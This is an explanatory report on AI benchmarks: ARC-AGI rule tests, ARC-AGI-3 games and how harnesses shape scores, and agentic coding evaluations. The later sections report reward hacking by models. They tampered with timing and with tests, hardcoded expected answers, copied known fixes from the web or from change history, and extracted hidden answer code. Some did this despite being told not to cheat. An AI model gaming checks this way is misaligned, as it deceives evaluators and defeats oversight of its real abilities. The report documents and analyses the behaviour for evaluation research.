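| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
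| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The true gap is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many were probably careless descriptions of the right idea. People's rules also mentioned shapes and objects much more often than the models' rules, which referred more to cells, rows and values.

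Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and someone who had to work from numbers might also look for patterns in them. Beger and colleagues accept this, but they object to the common assumption that a high score on the numerical version shows human-like reasoning. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer, though in over 90 percent of the cases they checked, the grid followed from the rule.

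When the models received pictures, the scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 drew 29 percent of the grids correctly but gave the intended rule for 40 percent of the tasks. Gemini drew 6 percent correctly and gave the rule for 24 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still draw the wrong grid. A low score on the picture version therefore reflects trouble with reading and drawing grids as much as trouble with reasoning.

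All three models date from 2025, and there is some evidence that newer ones form more stable ideas. Mondorf and colleagues found that tasks were grouped in the internal activity of open models by the operation they required, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects, even when their rules and settings differed greatly. This grouping would be unlikely if the models relied only on accidental patterns in each puzzle. But the groups matched the operations much more closely than the concepts that ConceptARC's designers had in mind.

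The best model solved 63 percent of individual test grids, but it solved all ten grids on less than 24 percent of tasks. If its errors had been spread randomly across grids, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 percent of tasks. It had therefore learned some rules reliably and others only partly. One or two test grids per task are too few to distinguish these cases.

### Five uses of one rule

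Someone who understands a rule can normally do more with it than answer one question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) built a benchmark on this idea, *PotARCin*, and published it in September. They gave five models the examples from each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and tested five further uses of the rule:

- Define it, by writing a Python program that carries it out.
- Classify five new pairs of grids as following the rule or not.
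- Generate a new pair that follows it.
- Edit a faulty pair so that it follows the rule.
- Invert it, by working out an input that would give a certain output.

In the small task above, inverting the rule means seeing a green row above two red ones and placing the grey cells on the right, the left and the left. This is hardly more difficult than the original question for someone who understands the rule.

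A model passed a task only if it succeeded at all five uses. The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed over two runs. The fourth column shows what the all-five score would be if success at each use were independent of success at the others.

| Model | Public tasks, standard question | Public tasks, all five uses | All five, if unconnected | New tasks, standard question | New tasks, all five uses |
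|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

On the public tasks, success rates fell by 25 to 52 points when the models had to manage all five uses. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 came last on the standard question but did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on all five uses, a similarity the standard score didn't show.

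Much of the fall comes from requiring the model to succeed at all five uses. A model that succeeds at each use 80 percent of the time, independently, will succeed at all five only 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded at the separate uses 74 to 85 percent of the time, not far from its 84 percent on the standard question.

Beger and colleagues tried to separate general unreliability from a real failure to carry a rule from one use to another. They chose 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and tested it repeatedly. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when it tried five different uses once each, and in 20.2 percent when it tried a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant but small. In this sample, most of the failures came from general unreliability, which repeating a single use would also have exposed.

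They also report that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program was right but its answer on another use of the rule was wrong, the answer matched the program only 21 percent of the time on the public tasks. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the frequency of such errors is more informative. On tasks where GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program, it misjudged only 90 of 3,185 pairs, but it failed to generate a valid new pair in 113 of 639 attempts and to invert the rule in 80 of 639. It handled each use in a separate conversation, so it could not look back at its program.

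The results on the new tasks look much worse, at 1 to 8 percent. On the standard question alone, the models scored 17 to 64 percent, well below their scores on the public tasks, which at least some of them had practised on. The new tasks being unfamiliar could explain this, but so could their being harder. The researchers estimate that the new tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. They have no formal human results to confirm this, because they only checked that at least one colleague other than a task's author could solve it. They also don't know how many ordinary people would pass all five uses, since plenty of people who find ARC easy cannot write a Python program.

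The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort to save money. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's all-five score on the public tasks dropped from 37.6 to 21.8 percent, so more reasoning might have raised the other scores. All five models had stronger rivals by November 2026. PotARCin is good evidence that the standard ARC question overstated what these models could reliably do with a rule, but weak evidence about the systems that now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

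### ARC Prize's defence

ARC Prize accepts that practice has made its first two tests less informative, but it argues that the tests, which it has called a "scientific canary", were still useful. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved until o3, when they rose sharply. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of models that could reason about unfamiliar problems. It adds that the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores during 2025 tracked the improvements that made AI coding agents useful.

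ARC-AGI-1 worked as an early sign of AI progress because scores on it jumped at the right moment. Reasoning models went on to earn gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to solve every problem at a major programming contest, so the jump reflected more than skill with coloured grids. Although o3 had practised on public tasks, the jump still counts as a sign of progress because earlier competitors could practise on them too.

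But the score alone could not have given that signal. The combined puzzle solvers that scored 81 percent in 2024 did as well as o3 without any comparable ability outside ARC. Chollet could treat o3's result as important because he knew it came from a general-purpose model, as in Stuart Armstrong's example of the rat-tracking machine. Outsiders no longer have that knowledge once developers may also have trained their general models on many ARC-like tasks. The rise in the winning competition score from 24 to 91 percent in a year is therefore harder to interpret than the leap in 2024.

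The foundation's remedy is to make the private tasks unlike the public examples. It tried to do this in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games without instructions.

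## How the test set-up shapes the skill in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 handmade games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one of up to five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to find out that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and then work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

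Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder and gave them mostly different rules. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes the foundation's test for games that were too alike. Two games were probably not distinct enough if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

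Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation bases its statement that people can solve all of the games on this result, so the statement does not mean that a typical person can.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think at length or run a program that simulates the game without lowering its score.

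For each level, let h be the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and let a be the number the system took. The foundation's formula is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If h is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25 percent. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise blind trial and error. It stops official runs at five times the median human action count, so a finished level earns at least about 4 percent.

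Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficient it is. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. A system takes 10 on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Taking twice the baseline earns a quarter of a level's weight, so the system scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 31.7 percent. A system that finishes every level slowly may score no better than one that plays efficiently but gets stuck halfway.

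The paper is inconsistent about the limit of 1.15. The formula applies the limit before squaring, so a system can earn up to 132 percent on a level it completes very efficiently, while the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 percent. No game can score more than 100 percent overall, but the surplus from one level can make up for inefficiency on another. On the last of five levels, the surplus is worth up to 10.8 points under the formula and 5 under the text. The difference hardly matters for weak systems, but it could change the ranking of those close to 100 percent.

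### Near zero, or 97 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4 percent, GPT-5.4 0.2 percent and Grok 4.20 0.1 percent. Each model had the same short instructions, which said it was playing a game and had to win, and the foundation supplied no tools.

Much simpler systems had scored higher in a trial contest in the summer of 2025. The winner, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It tried those actions in search of a winning combination. The scores are not directly comparable because the games were different, but a system could evidently make some progress by finding which actions had an effect.

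ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, mistook one unfamiliar game for the arcade game Breakout. In a game with a paint container, Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 percent, noticed within six moves that it could turn the container and dip it, but never connected the two facts. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from this mistake in the second level, which required it to push shapes into matching places. Winning a level is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the game.

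A different harness could change the results greatly. Before the launch, the foundation had paid researchers, who could then see only three of the public games, to build harnesses. A team at Duke University let Opus 4.6 write Python programs to search the record of its own moves. With this harness, the model's score on a version of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 percent, but its score on another game stayed at 0.

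The foundation concludes that the models could read the grid and use the controls all along, and the 97.1 percent result supports this well. It also concludes that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games. The two examples don't quite support that, because the harness helped with one of the two games, and neither was among the three that the researchers had worked with.

The foundation published a program that gets 100 percent on every public game by replaying a person's moves, so a perfect score on those games does not by itself show that a system has learned anything. The foundation therefore excluded scores on public games and scores from specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard, and set up a separate one where developers report their own results.

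### What a model remembers between moves

Anyone who builds a harness, even a minimal one, has to make choices for the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not specify these choices, not even whether the model sees a picture, a grid of numbers or a summary of the objects.

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the official harness was holding back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's private games and 13.3 percent on the public ones. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the problem to memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the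 game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the model could see at most about 42 past pictures.

Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it generated about a sixth as much text.

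Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products, so the gain is hard to dismiss as a trick. Sol's earlier score had partly measured how well it could play after losing its previous reasoning, a handicap the human testers did not have. The result also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's account of GPT-5.5. In one game, that model's reasoning kept returning to whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong, as a player's might after forgetting earlier conclusions.

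OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, however, and its experiment covered only the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Claude's official score comes from the harder private games. The article also reports the response of François Chollet, the test's designer, who still ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

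Other developers gave their models much more help. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that instructs the model to write a program predicting what each action will do. After every move, the model compares the prediction with the result and corrects the program if they differ. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves, and the simulated moves don't count as actions. Sol scored 85.1 percent on the public games with this harness.

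Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* and got about 99 percent with two Claude models and 95 percent with Sol. They used a stronger model or more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result, so a single attempt would probably score lower. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave a coding agent no game-specific instructions, but still had to close channels through which earlier versions could have picked up information they were not meant to have.

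These systems are good evidence that the models can carry out a sensible method of learning a game, but weaker evidence that the models would have thought of the method themselves. More help does not always improve play. Tufa Labs, whose small open model led the foundation's competition in June, told ARC Prize that handmade tools had hurt the model's play and that letting it improvise worked better.

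### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI offers to its customers. The table gives the private-game scores reported in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

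| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

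In the table, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. When hidden reasoning is off, a model may reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If this explains the gap, Astra scored lower at low effort because the harness did not keep its hidden reasoning.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did too, and that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

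Which Astra score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage under them. But the harness also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its memory, a skill the human testers never needed. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning it preserves, so outsiders have less evidence of how the model won.

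With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline is a median, so a typical successful player would beat it about half the time. The foundation had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could win, but Astra's results contradicted this.

Counting actions leaves out the money spent on each game, though. This run cost about $315 a game across 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved, however many moves they took. The models aren't told how the foundation will score them either, but a model can deliberate before every move for as long as its developer is willing to pay.

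### Astra's notation and tools

The foundation designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Astra's runs also include a lot of note-taking and programming.

Astra often used its own shorthand for the notes it chose to carry forward. In a game whose coloured parts change length and rotate, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. In another game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

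ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that lets a model execute code. Astra wrote different tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. In more complex runs, it built small software libraries. NVIDIA's harness included instructions for its agents to write such programs, whereas ARC Prize presents Astra's programs as the model's own work and mentions no such instruction.

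The recordings show that Astra wrote the notes and programs, but the origin of that ability can only be inferred. The test runs could not have trained it, since a commercial model's parameters stay fixed while customers use it. Training on code and mathematics, which are full of compact symbols, could easily have taught Astra to invent a shorthand. The standard harness would then have revealed the skill by making it useful, because only what Astra wrote down carried over to the next move. If OpenAI instead trained the model on many similar games with limited memory, the benchmark would have helped produce the skill.

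Two experiments could help decide between these explanations. One would compare Astra before and after any training on such games. The other would give Astra a different kind of long task, with the same memory limit, and see whether it invents a notation there too. ARC Prize reports neither experiment. It is also unclear how much the shorthand contributed to the score. Testing this would require replacing the notes with plain sentences that contain the same information and seeing whether Astra played worse.

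The programs raise a problem for the test's construct validity. The designers kept words, numbers and cultural symbols out of the games so that outside knowledge would not help, but knowing how to write a maze solver does help. A program that predicts an unfamiliar world is a model of that world, and building such models is one of the abilities the designers wanted to measure. However, a system that was just as good at forming ideas about new games but could not program would do worse in PRO-LONG. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

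### Scores by the end of 2026

ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent on November 17, but its results page does not specify the harness. Faisal reports that the model needed the provider adapter to reach that score and scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
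| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is an inference, because the results page gives 97.7 percent without naming a harness and Faisal gives 81.2 percent for the standard one. If the inference is right, the leader changes with the harness. Claude leads by more than ten points when a model has to rely on its own notes, but GPT-6.2 leads by two points when a model can keep its reasoning.

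Competition entries have also improved. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, not enough for the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with agents that test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. The agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they can still use after the earlier conversation is gone. Frieder did no training on the test games, although one submission used a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. These systems are purpose-built, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than an unprepared model's would be.

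Some models that do well on the earlier ARC puzzles fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.82 percent. A different harness might raise the lower scores, but gaps this large suggest that the games require more than skill with static grids.

### Whether saturation means general intelligence

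In September, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that scores had almost no room left to rise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that, when asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He added that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that we are now in the AGI era. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

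There is a serious case for his view. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how far AI still fell short. Astra, a general-purpose model, then closed the measured gap on games it had not seen, using fewer actions than most people. In a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

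TechRepublic's article makes Astra's lead over people look wider than the evidence supports. It compares Astra's score of 99.9 percent with 48 percent for an average human tester. Astra's score comes from the private games, but the 48 percent is OpenAI's own estimate, published in July alongside results for the public games. The comparison of actions per level is better evidence that Astra outperformed people.

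ARC Prize said after testing Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", consistent with its statement at launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is not true of most human work. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI.

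A narrow test can show that an AI lacks an ability, but passing it can't show that the AI has every other ability it needs. Astra's result therefore removed one good reason to deny that AI had reached general intelligence, but left open whether there were others. Brockman's supporters could object that no result will ever count if every beaten test only leads to another. This objection doesn't change what a narrow test can show, but it has some force because the foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition.

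How Astra became so good at the games also matters, but outsiders do not know. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop said the leading AI companies were paying far more attention to it than to earlier versions, according to Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026). They could have trained their models on large numbers of generated games, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The foundation wants its official scores to represent systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

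The evidence on this point is mixed. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful. Several companies passed 95 percent within about ten weeks of each other, which could mean that models were improving generally or that everyone was training for the same test. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' broad index of AI capability, no higher than the model it replaced. A large general improvement would probably have raised that score, although the index may contain little that resembles learning an unfamiliar game. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

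## Tests in which agents can find the answers or satisfy the marker

A player in ARC-AGI-3 normally has nowhere to look up the answers, but other tests let an AI system use a whole computer. Such a system, called an agent, is a model that works in many steps, opening files, running programs or searching the web, while a harness carries out its commands and returns the results. The marker in a written test compares answers with a key, while the marker in an agent test is usually a program that inspects what the agent has produced or changed, for instance by checking whether faulty software now works.

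These tests are closer to real work than exam questions are, but they give an agent two new ways to get a high score. It may find the answer in its surroundings, or it may satisfy the checking program without doing the task. Both are reward hacking, which means getting a mark or reward without doing the task it was meant for.

### A coding task from complaint to mark

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks built from faults that users reported and programmers later fixed in public Python software. One task concerns Pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of data a variable holds, and asked for diagram labels such as "a : String".

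The benchmark gives the agent the complaint and a copy of the software from before the repair. The agent edits the code until it judges that the fault is fixed. A marking program then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The first group fails on the old software and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group already passes on the old software and should still pass if the agent has not broken anything else. The agent earns the mark only if every test passes.

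The user wanted better diagrams. The mark can come apart from that aim at five points.

| Part of the test | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They omit a detail that the tests require | A correct repair fails |
| Training data | They include the original repair | The agent can recall the answer |
| Environment | It contains the original repair or gives access to it | The agent can copy the answer |
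| Hidden tests | They check only part of the job | An incomplete repair passes |
| Marking program | It runs where the agent can alter it | The agent can pass without any repair |

The instructions for the Pyreverse task omit a function name that the hidden tests require. The programmers who fixed the original fault added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests load it by that name. Many valid repairs therefore fail, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. An agent that remembers the original repair already knows the name, so it can outscore an agent that programs better but doesn't remember the repair.

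*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of a newer benchmark, gives examples of the last two faults. The tests for one temporary data store checked only how it handled errors, so a version that never stored anything would pass. The original marking program also ran in the workspace the agent had just used. A script got full marks by tampering with the software that runs the tests, without repairing anything.

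Code can also pass the tests without cheating and still be inadequate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a human review.

### Tampering in METR's tests

METR also found models cheating in its own tests that year, and OpenAI's system card for the model o3 summarises the results. METR detected reward hacking in about 1 percent of o3's attempts overall, but the rate varied greatly between tasks. In one task, the agent has to make a graphics-card operation run faster, and its mark depends on the measured time. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 interfered with the timing so that the recorded time was implausibly short. Without METR's checks, those runs would have looked like excellent engineering, but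 METR scored them as zero.

Asking the model not to reward hack made little difference in METR's tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for five prompts in a setting where reward hacking was already common. The rate was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95 percent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. With each of two other additions, it was 70 percent. All these figures are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences may be due to chance. Reward hacking remained common with every prompt, however, and METR concluded that the models did it despite knowing that users did not want it.

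### ImpossibleBench

METR could count only the cheating it detected, and it may have missed some. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the instructions. One task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with 3 as the divisor, only 12 and 18 qualify, so the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires a count of 3. A function that follows the instructions fails this test, so any pass shows that the agent took a shortcut.

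The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole software projects, when one expected value was wrong, and 54 percent when the altered tests contradicted each other. On the shorter, single-file tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent.

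Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and gave the expected answer, or code that made any comparison return true. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Other studies differ on the effect of capability, and Rogero calls the results mixed.

These rates would overstate cheating on ordinary tasks, because an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat. They also depend heavily on the set-up. On the short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. On whole projects, the strict prompt only lowered its rate from 66 to 54 percent. When agents could flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Some of the cheating by OpenAI's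 models therefore happened because the set-up gave them no acceptable way to give up.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which cut successful cheating to almost zero but lowered scores on the unaltered benchmark because agents lost useful feedback. Making the tests readable but not editable restored those scores and stopped agents from editing them, though an agent could still write code to fit a test it had read.

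### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, but agents could still score for the wrong reasons. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after experts removed faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench, and developers began using it as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

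Faulty checks were one reason. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair, as in the Pyreverse task, or checked for features that the instructions did not mention. The percentage applies only to the tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, an honest agent cannot score above 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for better programming to raise it.

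The other reason was exposure in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the later version of the software that had this option, and it expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

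OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed part of them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The results show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score, so they can't be used to correct the published scores.

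Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit, which estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation.

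### Looking up the repair during the test

A model that has never seen a fix in training may still find it during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's June 2026 report for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an automated audit of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts, usually from the public web and sometimes from later versions left in the software's change history. Cursor then removed that history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the test again.

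| Model | Open set-up | Sealed set-up | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum setting | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point. Cursor narrowed the newer models' lead by sealing the test, so some of their apparent progress had come from getting better at finding the answers.

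The 63 percent figure overstates the inflation. In the open set-up, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks and had looked up the answer to about 400 of them. In the sealed set-up, it still passed about 534. If it solved the same 236 or so unaided both times, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it had previously looked up. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied repairs on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them with the source blocked. So models often copied repairs they could have produced themselves. Some of the fall in passes may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

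A newer model may copy less. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted websites that host code. The prompts and software differed from Cursor's, so the gap between the two Claude models is uncertain. After the researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, blocked the internet and moved the marking to a clean workspace, Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent. That score is much better evidence of programming ability than the same score in an open set-up, although the model may still remember some repairs from training.

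In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would search for an answer that had been removed. Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, deleted every trace of the later repairs, blocked the internet and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model still tried to find the repair, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history first, and some then searched its underlying storage and the rest of the computer.

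Gui's most serious category includes actions that could be innocent. For example, it counts looking through the installed software as searching for the answer, but one of the tasks is to fix a fault in software installation. Gui also argues that models learned to search for answers as a shortcut in training environments with leaks, and that the habit is "not a sign of intelligence". This explanation is plausible because training rewards a copied repair as much as an original one, but Gui tested only finished models and did not vary their training.

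### When cheating determines the result

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled people. For o3 in 2025, it was about an hour and a half. METR counted successful reward hacks as failures, but there were so few that this made little difference to the estimate.

That had changed by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability now depended mostly on how METR treated runs with cheating.

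| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

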